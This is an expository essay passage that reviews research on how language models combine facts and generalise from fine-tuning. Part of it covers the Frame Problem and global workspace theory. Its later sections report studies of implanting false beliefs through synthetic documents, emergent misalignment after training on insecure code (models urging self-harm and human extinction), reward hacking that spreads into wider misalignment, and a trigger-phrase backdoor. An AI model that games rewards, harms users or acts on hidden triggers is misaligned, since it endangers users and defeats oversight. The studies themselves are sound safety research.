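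Biran and colleagues looked for signs of this in six open models. They copied the network's internal state at one word and one layer into a separate prompt, which listed "Syria", "Leonardo DiCaprio" and "Samsung" with a short description of each and ended with a blank. If the model filled the blank with John Lennon, the copied state already encoded him. They found the bridge at the end of phrases like "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer usually appeared later, at the last word of the question.

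In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed despite having both facts. Four of the six models showed this delay, though it was small in one. In the other two, Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the bridge appeared slightly earlier in the failures.

The team then put the state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the network continue from there. At least one such move produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong. That figure is an upper limit on what the method can do, because the researchers picked the best pair of layers after seeing the results. A 32-layer network has 496 possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer, so some of the successes may have been lucky.

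If the explanation is right, two remedies should work. The first is to put the intermediate answer into the model's input. When a model writes "John Lennon" before answering, the name becomes part of its input, and the model can use all its layers to look up Lennon's spouse. Supplying the fact from an outside document has a similar effect. The second remedy is a looped transformer, which runs its output through the same layers again, giving the second lookup a full set of layers without writing anything down.

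If the network stored facts at random depths, half of all pairs would be in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues point out that, under this explanation, models should answer at least half of all two-hop questions correctly, and perhaps more, since they may store some facts in several places.

### Invented spouses and cities

One experiment tested this with invented people, so that no model could already have read the answers. Each of 693 sets linked three names, as in "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". For 450 sets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, to encourage the models to learn how to combine such facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings.

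All four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, learned the single facts and could usually combine them when allowed to write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance on the 243 held-back questions.

The researchers then forced the facts into the right order across the layers by training only the lower layers of a Llama 3 model on the spouses and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They also rewarded the network for representing the bridge inside layer 10, and it learned to do so for the training questions but not for new ones. Storing the facts in the wrong order may contribute to the failure, but correcting the order was not enough.

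Balesni and colleagues suggest that the network also represents the bridge in the wrong form. It learns who Russ married by producing "Hay" as an output, and where Hay was born by starting from "Hay" as an input. To answer a two-hop question, it needs one internal state that can serve as both, but training on the separate facts never requires it to form one. In Wu's terms, this would be a failure of consistency, since the network would have two incompatible representations of the same person.

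The models did better in other conditions. Llama 3 8B answered some questions correctly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated sets of facts. It could also combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, it could sometimes name the language's creator without writing "Scala" first.

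Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions, or roughly a third of those for which it could recall both facts. This shows that a language model can internally combine two facts from separate texts, because nobody could have already written down the answers. The real fact was always the second hop, and later experiments suggest that this order matters.

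### What changes when a model has seen combinations

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of their models' training data. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birthday, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer, a place of work, one friend and one enemy. Then they trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on everyone's biographies. For one group, the exposed people, the training text also contained combined facts, such as when a person's closest friend was born. The remaining people appeared only in ordinary biographies, and their friends and enemies all came from their own group.

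Without any combined text, the model recalled 97% of single facts and almost none of the two-hop ones. The researchers then tried nine kinds of additional text, of which these three are representative:

| Additional text about the exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, other people | Single facts, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
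| Sentences that leave the bridge out | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured data | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Naming the bridge did not help by itself, perhaps because the test questions leave it out. No form of text helped with people who had never appeared in a combination. Forgetting cannot explain this, because if the model recalls 82% of single facts about these people, it should recall both facts for about two-thirds of the questions, but it answered only 1% correctly. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at chance for everyone.

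Karmim and colleagues conclude that the additional text taught associations about particular people instead of a general method for combining facts. They argue that no number of parameters can make up for the missing exposure. However, their combination experiments used only small models, and the largest network in their size comparison had 774 million parameters. They acknowledge that long natural documents, which often mention related facts together, might provide the exposure without anyone planning it.

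Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more abstract experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 made-up items, and on examples that combined these facts. The combined examples used only 95% of the facts, so the team could test whether it mattered which hop relied on a fact that had never appeared in a combined example.

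After long training, the model reached perfect accuracy on new questions when both facts had appeared in other combinations during training. Accuracy improved later on questions where only the first fact had never appeared in a combination. When the second fact had never appeared in one, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

The team traced the failure to how the network divided the work between its layers. By the fifth of its eight layers, the network had identified the bridge, and it represented the same item in much the same way whichever question had led to it. When a question needed only one fact, the lower layers had already found the answer by that point. The upper layers only converted that answer into output, so they learned to look up a second fact only from combined examples. If a fact never appeared in a combined example, the lower layers stored it but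 the upper layers could not use it.

This refines the layer-order explanation. Combining facts depends on whether the later layers have learned to start from an internal result, and learning a fact on its own gives them no practice at that. To test this, the team trained only the upper layers on the neglected facts, presenting each fact as internal states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop examples.

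### Running the layers twice

A looped network does not need that additional training, because the layers that perform the second lookup are the same ones that learned the facts. Zhang and colleagues made their network's upper four layers share weights with the lower four. They tried this in two designs and on two kinds of data, made-up symbols and sentences based on real facts:

| Facts that had appeared in combinations | Standard network, made-up data | Looped networks, all four set-ups |
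|---|---|---|
| Both | Perfect | 0.99–1.00 |
| Only the second | Reliable after long training | 0.97–0.99 |
| Only the first | Near chance | 0.74–0.97 |
| Neither | Near chance | 0.54–0.84 |

The internal states changed as the explanation predicts. The team compared the network's state when it had worked out the bridge with its state when it read the bridge's name. The similarity was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. Sharing layers had forced both forms of the bridge into a common format.

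A loop is not always enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) divided an invented world into two separate halves and showed their models combinations of facts from only one half. A plain looped transformer never answered more than 1.2% of questions about the other half correctly. The amount of practice may explain the difference. Zhang and Chen used two combined examples for each fact in the first half (and four in a further test), whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues used about seven for each fact they combined.

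Zhang and Chen improved the loop by changing what passes between its two rounds. Their design, Baton, converts the result of the first round into the form of an input word:

c = Σ_v q(v) W_v

Here q(v) is the probability the model gives to word v coming next, and W_v is the list of numbers that represents v when it appears in the input. If the model is almost certain that the next word is "Lennon", c is nearly the same as the input it would have received if someone had typed "Lennon". The network can therefore pass an intermediate result back to itself without producing any text.

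Two of the three versions of Baton answered 98% to 100% of the questions about the unseen half at their best, provided training tested only the final answers. When the researchers passed on the raw internal state instead of converting it, accuracy ended at no more than 3%, even though that state identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions. This is strong evidence that a network can have the right intermediate result but be unable to use it because of its form.

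Zhang and Chen think two other conditions matter. Both lookups should use the same computation that answers single questions. The network must be unable to copy an answer it worked out in the first round when it reaches the second, because copying would remove the need to keep practising the lookup.

However, Baton's success did not last when the networks were trained to predict every word, as ordinary language models are. In the best version, accuracy on the unseen half peaked at 78% on average across six runs, then fell to 49%, with final results between 14% and 86%. The networks could still recall every individual fact and generally still found the bridge, but they got worse at the second lookup.

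The problem seems to come from training the network to predict words in the middle of combined sentences, which the earlier words do not determine. After "the mother of Ana's", for example, the next word could be "birthplace" or "employer". Training the network on the full range of possible next words, instead of the one that followed, raised peak accuracy to 93% but did not prevent the decline. When the researchers also trained it to predict only the answers in combined sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. These were tiny networks reading a single sentence pattern, so nobody yet knows whether the same problem limits large models.

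### Answers that appear before the bridge

Results from longer chains do not always fit the idea that a network looks up one fact after another. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the copying method of Biran and colleagues to questions of up to four hops, using GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. When Llama 3 answered four-hop questions correctly, the final answer first became readable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. This cannot happen if the network has to find each bridge before looking up the next item. They did not see this reversal in two-hop questions, which provide most of the evidence for the layer-order explanation.

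The researchers propose that the early layers recall many loosely related items at once and that later layers select among them. The answer can then appear early as a tentative candidate. When the researchers corrupted these early states, the probability of the right answer fell, so the early candidate seems to influence the result. But it could come from a learned association between the question's subject and its answer, in which case the model would not be following the chain at all. The four-hop sample was also small, with 275 correct answers from Llama 3 and 42 from GPT-J.

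Khandelwal and Pavlick found similar variety in two-hop tasks. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, its middle layers clearly contained the opposite in English. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they almost always found no trace of the director inside the model. Models tended to go directly from input to answer, without the intermediate step, when the same shift in the network's numerical representations led from most inputs to their answers. The route a model took had little to do with its accuracy.

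A direct route works well for familiar questions, but it cannot combine arbitrary pairs of facts because it depends on a pattern the model has already learned between inputs and answers. For example, a model that had learned to link the names of cleaning products to their hazards might identify the hazard of a new product with a typical name but not of one with an unusual name.

### Facts in the prompt

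If both facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) tested whether that makes them easy to combine. The prompt gives the birth years of three people. It then introduces three more, states only whose birth year each one shares, and asks when one of the second three was born. The prompt is seven short sentences long, and guessing among the three years is right a third of the time.

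He trained 64 models from scratch with up to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text. Some were Transformers, and others were linear models, which compress the preceding text into a fixed-size memory instead of accessing every earlier word. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers scored about 50%, and every other configuration trained on a trillion tokens stayed within five points of guessing. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text among the sentences removed most of the Transformers' advantage. When the prompt stated the required year directly and contained no unrelated text, every configuration scored at least 99%.

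The order in which a network stores facts cannot explain this result, because all the facts were in the prompt. These models seem not to have learned to follow a link from one sentence to another. They were base models, without the later training that teaches a chatbot to answer questions. The Llama 3 8B model that had some success in Balesni's prompt test had received that training. The closely related Llama 3.1 8B was also trained on about 15 times as much text as Allen-Zhu's models. The skill may therefore develop later in training. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples to the training data early on, though he did not test this in these runs.

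### Why real facts do better

Larger models are better at combining real facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap on four tasks, covering books, parks, translation and arithmetic. It fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, which has 405 billion parameters, but it did not shrink between the 70-billion-parameter model and the largest. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons in writing before it answers. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

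This improvement is compatible with the failures on invented facts. A real fact may appear in thousands of texts. Some state the combined answer, and others add information about an item they identify only by description, such as "the country where she was born". Those descriptions give the network training in starting a lookup from a bridge that the text does not name. The invented facts in the failed experiments did not appear in either kind of text.

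The results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest why Llama 3 could connect a fictional programmer to the creator of Scala. The new fact was the first hop, and the second was a real fact that other texts had probably combined with other facts. Neither team tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, new knowledge should be easier to use at the start of a chain than at the end. For example, a model that learns that a new product contains acid could connect it to the familiar danger of mixing acid with bleach, but if it learns of a new danger in a familiar ingredient, it might not connect that danger to the products that contain the ingredient unless it writes out the intermediate step.

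The most reliable remedies make the intermediate result explicit, either in writing or as something equivalent to an input word. Soar's working memory does the same, and supporters of designed architectures can point to this similarity. But the similarity doesn't show that a designer has to write the rules, because the language models learned from training how to use a written step. A two-hop question also specifies which relations to follow, and the man at the sink has no such question to guide him.

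The standard network that Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied also gives some support to the case for specialised parts. Its lower layers looked up facts, its upper layers mostly prepared the output, and the two did not share a format. Carruthers's idea that language connects specialised parts fits the success of written reasoning, but Baton needed only the internal equivalent of a single word, with no grammar to join one domain to another.

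People who think one general learning process is enough can claim that a network does not need to see every pair of facts, but not that ordinary training lets it combine every stored fact with every other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that about seven combined examples per fact were enough for a network to answer new combinations of those facts. At that rate, a million facts would take about seven million examples, compared with the 500 billion pairs they form.

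Results are worse for longer chains. Karmim and colleagues cite research in which the data needed to learn latent reasoning grew exponentially with the number of hops. Their own models learned two-hop answers about the exposed people but did no better than chance on three-hop answers.

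## Does learning in one subject change behaviour in others?

A chemistry lesson is useful at the sink only if it changes what someone does when they are thinking about a smell instead of chemistry. Researchers test whether models learn this way by fine-tuning them, which means training an already trained model further on a small set of new texts. They then ask the model about things those texts never mention.

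Much of this work concerns out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts that appeared in its training data but not in the current input. In the talk *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs* (2023), Owain Evans compares two ways of asking a model whether B is true. If the prompt contains "A implies B" and "A", the model can read both and answer easily. If the two statements appeared only in separate training documents, and the model may not write out any steps, it has to connect them internally. It might find and combine them while answering, or training might already have combined them, so that the model only has to retrieve the conclusion.

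### Following, inferring and explaining

Evans's group first trained models on descriptions of how ten invented chatbots behave. One of them, Pangolin, always answers in German, but the models saw no examples of its answers. The researchers then asked about the weather and had the models reply as Pangolin. Models trained only on the original descriptions failed completely. Models trained on 300 GPT-4 paraphrases of each description performed fairly close to how they did when the description was in the prompt. They did much worse, though still better than chance, when the prompt named only the company behind Pangolin, which required them to recall that the company had made it.

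*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) introduced a harder form, in which no document states the fact. A hidden value z determines both the training documents and the test questions. The questions look nothing like the documents, and a model can do well on them only by working out z.

In one task, z was the identity of a city. The researchers replaced the names of Paris, Tokyo and three other cities with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving its distance or direction from a known place at least 2,000 kilometres away. Locating a city from exact distances normally takes three of them, and the team added noise to the distances, so the models had to combine information from many documents. When asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time without writing out steps. They also assigned a 57%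 probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

Other models inferred the definition of a function from pairs of inputs and outputs, or the bias of a coin from individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from an 80% coin with 90% confidence. The models' answers about these coins were not very accurate, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability. The team could use this alone to identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

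Combining two hidden values was harder. When the models had to apply one learned function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though their training included such combinations of other functions. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable and doubt that models of the time could use it on anything much more complex.

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether language models can infer an explanation from an observation. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots: Pangolin (which answers in German), Albatross (which gives wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). They then gave each model a conversation in which its earlier replies appeared to be in German, and asked for its name. GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% without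 the conversation. It could not identify the other two chatbots from similar conversations, and GPT-4o mini showed no sign of the ability.

Even the success with Pangolin may not involve two steps of reasoning. Imran and colleagues suggest that training may have stored "German" and "Pangolin" so close together that one activates the other. With only such an association, the model could not work out which chatbot would *not* have written the replies, but their experiments did not include that question.

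The descriptions also made later learning faster. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on examples with more and more words beginning with vowels, the copy already trained on descriptions of Axolotl took four rounds to use such words half the time, while a copy without that training took seven.

### Implanting a false belief

Unlike a made-up code name, a new fact can conflict with what a model already knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied such conflicts in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook passages, and the team fine-tuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

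One false claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C). To find out how widely the model used this claim, the researchers asked it for a program to run a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The budget is the least directly related to the claim, since temperature affects it only because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the team left out unclear cases.

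They also tested how firmly the model held the claim. They told it that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained classifiers on the internal states of a smaller Llama model to see whether implanted claims looked different from true ones.

| Type of claim | Example | How well it took hold |
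|---|---|---|
| Events after the original training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Widely used; classifiers could not detect any as false |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Widely used; classifiers missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly used and defended, but detectable |
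| Blatant errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some tasks, but fragile and detectable |

The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, and the law also affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The model still had its old knowledge alongside the new belief, and the wording of the task determined which one it used.

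Stating a claim in the prompt also made the model use it widely, but the model often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that even a model trained to accept facts listed in its prompt resisted push-back less well than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A third method, which edits the weights directly to change particular associations, did poorly on nearly every measure.

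With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, Slocum and colleagues found that paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. A model apparently learns to use a fact in many settings by training on text that presents it in many settings. This makes the result weaker evidence of flexible reasoning, because the description behind the documents also covered some of the claim's implications, and some answers that look like inferences may repeat the training text. The method also needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before models began to adopt most of the beliefs, whereas a chemistry teacher may mention chlorine only once.

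### From insecure code to bad advice

The researchers in those experiments wanted the new fact to spread, but in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found an effect that nobody had intended. They fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then responded to prompts unrelated to programming by telling users to electrocute themselves, suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and arguing for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users want.

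Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the prompts presented as educational. Neither had this effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The educational comparison is more informative because it suggests the models learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as its flaws.

The size of the effect is hard to measure. Most studies put a small set of questions to the model, have another model grade the answers and count those that score below some threshold, so the result depends on these choices. A model that has only become less competent can also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out questions from the same domain as the training data. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers,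 which were available for 12 of the datasets, showed almost no effect, so the harmful content seems to be responsible rather than fine-tuning itself. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) shows why controls matter. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using fewer than 100 different examples for each. Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

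Both copies changed, but in much the same way. On a scale of 0 to 9, the original model rated its support for ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, at 5, while both copies often answered 0. Both also became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. When asked to explain their more extreme answers, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

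Terry accepts that these results contradict the prediction, and suggests that the copies may have learned to express opinions of any kind or may have become less coherent. Training a third copy to name a favourite colour would help to show whether one of these explanations is right or whether the sport training had a specific effect. Without that comparison, the study is evidence that narrow training can disrupt answers on other subjects, but not that the model connected sport with politics.

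Broad effects can also survive an attempt to change the belief that seems to cause them. Models that learn reward hacking, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in a test, can become misaligned in other ways. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The models came to describe it favourably, but still became strongly misaligned once they learned to do it. Presenting it as acceptable in the prompt during the later training did prevent the wider misalignment. They conclude that training on documents can predictably add new associations but does not easily replace old ones, which fits the fragility of the claim about gravity.

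### One constant direction

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, propose that some of these effects involve very little reasoning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B using an adapter, a small add-on that learns while the original weights stay fixed. For an input x, an adapter in one layer adds

Δ(x) = BAx

to the numbers passing through the network, where training sets the matrices A and B. In principle, the addition could point in a different direction for every input. In practice, it was close to

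Δ(x) ≈ c(x) v

where v is a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, and c(x) only changes its size or sign. This was true even when the input was an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

In one task, the model learned to choose the safer option in a range of scenarios, although nothing in the data labelled the options as safe or risky. When asked afterwards, it described itself as cautious. A constant push towards the idea of caution would explain both the choices and the self-description more simply than the model reflecting on its own choices. The researchers converted v into the words it most resembled, which included "cautious", "lowering" and Chinese words for "reduce". They then trained a single vector from scratch, with no adapter, and it worked at least as well.

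In the hidden cities experiment, by contrast, the researchers added the vector only where the code name appeared. If v makes the later layers treat "City 50337" much as they would treat "Paris", the model can use everything it already knows about Paris, including its country and its food, without further training. The difficult inference took place during training, which searched for a vector that produced the right distances. This is the second of the two possibilities Evans described. The mechanism is simple, but it connects a new fact to old knowledge without affecting prompts about other cities.

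The experiments do not establish that every case of out-of-context reasoning works by adding a constant vector. The vectors that Wang and colleagues obtained bore little resemblance to the difference between the network's activity for the real name and for the code. Adapters spread across all the layers learned the training data for cities and functions but mostly failed the out-of-context questions. In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger phrase appeared. Adding a constant vector produced this context-dependent behaviour on prompts like those in training, probably because later layers combine the vector with the rest of the input. But neither the vector nor the adapters enabled the model to report that it had a trigger.

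Some researchers had reported that models misaligned by different datasets share a common "misalignment direction". Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found this only when the datasets had similar formats. In the open model Olmo, the directions produced by bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77. The directions for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. There does not seem to be a single direction for bad behaviour in general, though each dataset may still push a model in one main direction.

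### Spread that fits the context

As with the car-wash question, a general push towards a new behaviour can look like learning if a test includes only cases where that behaviour is right. Suppose a model warns about vinegar half the time when there is bleach in the drain and 5% of the time when there is none, so its selectivity is 0.45. Suppose training then multiplies the odds of a warning by 20 in every case. The model will warn in 95% of the dangerous cases, which looks like progress, but it will also warn in 51% of the harmless ones, and its selectivity falls slightly to 0.44.

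Training a model on a new fact can make it mention that fact where it isn't relevant. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on false documents about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then brought up the drug when someone asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. The researchers made this less frequent by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each document with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. The model still learned the fact, but it associated the tendency to mention it with the tag.

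An early experiment by Evans's group gives a small example of learning that affected behaviour only where it was relevant. They trained a Llama model on statements that a certain trick earns high scores from AI graders, then asked it for a film review that would score well. It used the trick 4% of the time, whereas a model without this training never did. When the prompt said that a human would judge the review, the trained model never used the trick. Evans describes the result as very preliminary, but the comparison with a human judge is the right one, because it checks whether the model ignores a fact when it doesn't apply.

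Emergent misalignment falls somewhere between a uniform change in behaviour and a response to the relevant features of each prompt. Li and colleagues measured how far each of 822 varied prompts lay from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07. The team averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out noise, so distance probably predicts single answers less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict which prompts would be affected.

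But closeness in this sense differs from relevance. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training data and changed only its format, for example by rewriting medical advice as program code, the effect fell by 52.5% on average. If factual knowledge spreads in the same way, which these experiments did not test, a lesson about bleach and acids would mostly affect other questions that look like chemistry and have much less influence on a request for help with a smelly drain, where it might prevent an accident. Training on varied documents can narrow that gap, but only for settings that someone, or a model writing the documents, has included.

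## How does a reasoner find the fact that matters?

Nobody can write training documents for every setting in which a fact might matter, so a flexible reasoner also has to find the right fact in situations no one foresaw. It cannot compare all its facts on the spot, because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs. Checking every pair in advance and storing a one-byte verdict on each would take about 500 gigabytes, roughly what a laptop holds. But the danger in the drain depends on three facts, and a table of triples would take 167 million gigabytes. Relevance also depends on a person's purpose, which no such table records. For example, the combination of bleach and acid matters to someone at a sink but not to someone checking the spelling on a shopping list.

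### The frame problem in logic

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower difficulty, which they called the frame problem, while trying to represent a changing world in formal logic. Suppose a robot knows that the tap is off and the window is shut, and has a rule that opening the window makes it open. This rule doesn't imply that the tap stays off. To conclude that, the robot needs another axiom stating that opening the window doesn't affect the tap. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 conditions, it needs up to 100,000 axioms, nearly all of them about things that don't change.

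McCarthy's own remedy was to assume that as little as possible changes. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott found a counterexample, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a victim. Two histories are possible: the victim dies, or the gun unloads itself during the wait and the victim survives. Each history contains one change after the loading, so the assumption does not favour the sensible one.

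A later solution, which Raymond Reiter used, needs only one axiom per condition. For a condition c and an action a at time t,

c(t+1) ⟺ makes(a, c) ∨ [c(t) ∧ ¬undoes(a, c)]

A condition holds after an action if the action brings it about, or if it held before and the action does not end it. This rule reduces 100,000 axioms to 1,000. By about 1990, logicians had largely solved the problem in its original form.

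The solution works only if someone has listed what each action changes. If the list for pouring vinegar leaves out chlorine, the robot will conclude that the air in the kitchen stays clean. It can efficiently work out the consequences of the effects on its list, but it can't detect that one is missing.

### Fodor's wider problem

Philosophers adopted the name "frame problem" for a broader question about relevance, and Fodor gave that question its best-known form. He argued that forming beliefs differs from perception in two ways. First, any fact may bear on any other. Botany can constrain astronomy, for example, because tree rings preserve traces of ancient solar storms. Second, people judge a belief partly by how well it fits with everything else they believe. If a kitchen smells like a swimming pool, the cause could be chlorine gas or a wet towel. The more reasonable explanation depends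 on whether anyone has been swimming, whether there is bleach nearby, and how much each explanation would require one to revise other beliefs.

From this, Fodor built an argument against the view that central reasoning is computation of the familiar kind:

1. Thinking is computation, in which rules transform symbols.
2. A rule responds only to the local structure of the symbols it works on, meaning their parts and how those parts are arranged.
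3. How reasonable a belief is depends on global properties, such as how much it simplifies the whole set of beliefs. The same belief can simplify one person's view of the world and complicate another's.
4. The rules must therefore either miss what makes a belief reasonable or take in the whole set every time, which would take far too long.

A series of local steps can compute a global property, so the second premise is true only of single steps. A program that adds up the lengths of all its rules looks at one rule at a time, but the total describes the whole set. Solomonoff's ideal learner uses such a total to measure simplicity. The program doesn't need to recalculate the total each time the set changes. If a new rule takes 60 bits and makes 90 bits of other rules unnecessary, it saves 30 bits whatever else the set contains. The hard part is finding the rules that the new one makes unnecessary.

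The third premise describes an ideal that people rarely meet. Fodor modelled belief formation on science, where a community may need decades to notice that two fields are relevant to each other. A man at a sink has a few seconds, and the bleach survey suggests that many people in his place would miss the connection. A theory of human thought has to explain only as much sensitivity to distant facts as people actually show.

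The last step doesn't allow for a reasoner that has access to every belief without consulting all of them, a possibility Samuels raised with his example of the library card.

Language models also give reason to doubt the first two premises. Most do not store facts as separate symbols that rules can inspect. To produce each word or word fragment, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations and uses nearly all its weights, whichever facts matter. But the two-hop experiments show that using all the weights does not guarantee that the model will combine two facts stored in them.

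Fodor's argument shows that a theory of reasoning is incomplete until it explains how a reasoner chooses which beliefs to consult without first examining the others. The argument does not prove that a computer cannot reason flexibly.

### Settling for good enough

Carruthers answers that people use fast heuristics, simple procedures that stop as soon as they reach an acceptable answer. For example, someone choosing between two products might compare them on the clue she trusts most and look at a second clue only if the first doesn't settle the choice. Such a procedure can draw on any belief but uses only a few each time.

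The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In principle, it is worth recalling another fact as long as

p × H > c

where p is the chance that the fact will prevent some harm, H is the size of the harm and c is the cost of recalling it. Suppose there is one chance in 100,000 that the next fact will save the man from an accident he would pay $100,000 to avoid. Recalling it is then worth a dollar. If a second of thought costs him half a cent, he should keep thinking.

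A reasoner cannot work out the probability that each of a million facts matters without considering them all, which is what a heuristic is supposed to avoid. Real heuristics use substitutes that are easy to compute, such as how recently a fact was useful, but these tend to ignore how much harm overlooking the fact would do. ACT-R's activation formula ignores this too, which makes rare dangers hard to recall.

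People partly make up for the difficulty of finding the relevant fact with habits tied to kinds of situation. For example, reading the label before combining two cleaning products takes a few seconds and requires no chemistry. The habit works because someone who knew the chemistry saw the danger and put a warning on the label. Such habits make familiar dangers easy to avoid, but they help less when nobody has yet connected the relevant facts.

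### A global workspace

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed a different arrangement in 1988. According to the summary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. A global workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information at a time and broadcasting it to all of them, so that any processor can act on it. Baars meant this as a theory of conscious access, to explain why people can report and reason about some information while their brains process the rest unnoticed. But it also suggests how a mind might find relevant facts.

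In the kitchen, the process could go like this:

1. The workspace broadcasts the plan to pour vinegar down the drain.
2. Every specialist reads it at once. One offers salad dressing, another offers "acid", and a third offers the memory of pouring bleach ten minutes ago.
3. The offers compete, and the bleach wins and goes out to everyone.
4. The specialist that knows about acids now has both ingredients, and it offers chlorine.

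Murray Shanahan and Baars argued in 2005 that a global workspace answers Fodor's worry, because each specialist process checks whether it has something to contribute, so no central process has to search everything the mind knows. If each of a million facts is compared with the contents of the workspace, three broadcasts take three million comparisons. Even a machine making them one at a time, at a billion a second, would finish in three milliseconds. At the same speed, it would need more than five years to check every set of three facts.

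This efficiency depends on the right contributions winning. If salad dressing wins the first round, the next broadcast will prompt thoughts of lettuce. Something has to score the memory of bleach above the salad dressing recipe before the reasoner has worked out that bleach matters. Shanahan and Baars showed how a mind could consider a huge number of facts efficiently, but the quality of its choice still depends on how each specialist rates its own contribution. Heuristics don't solve that part of the relevance problem either.

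### A workspace inside a language model

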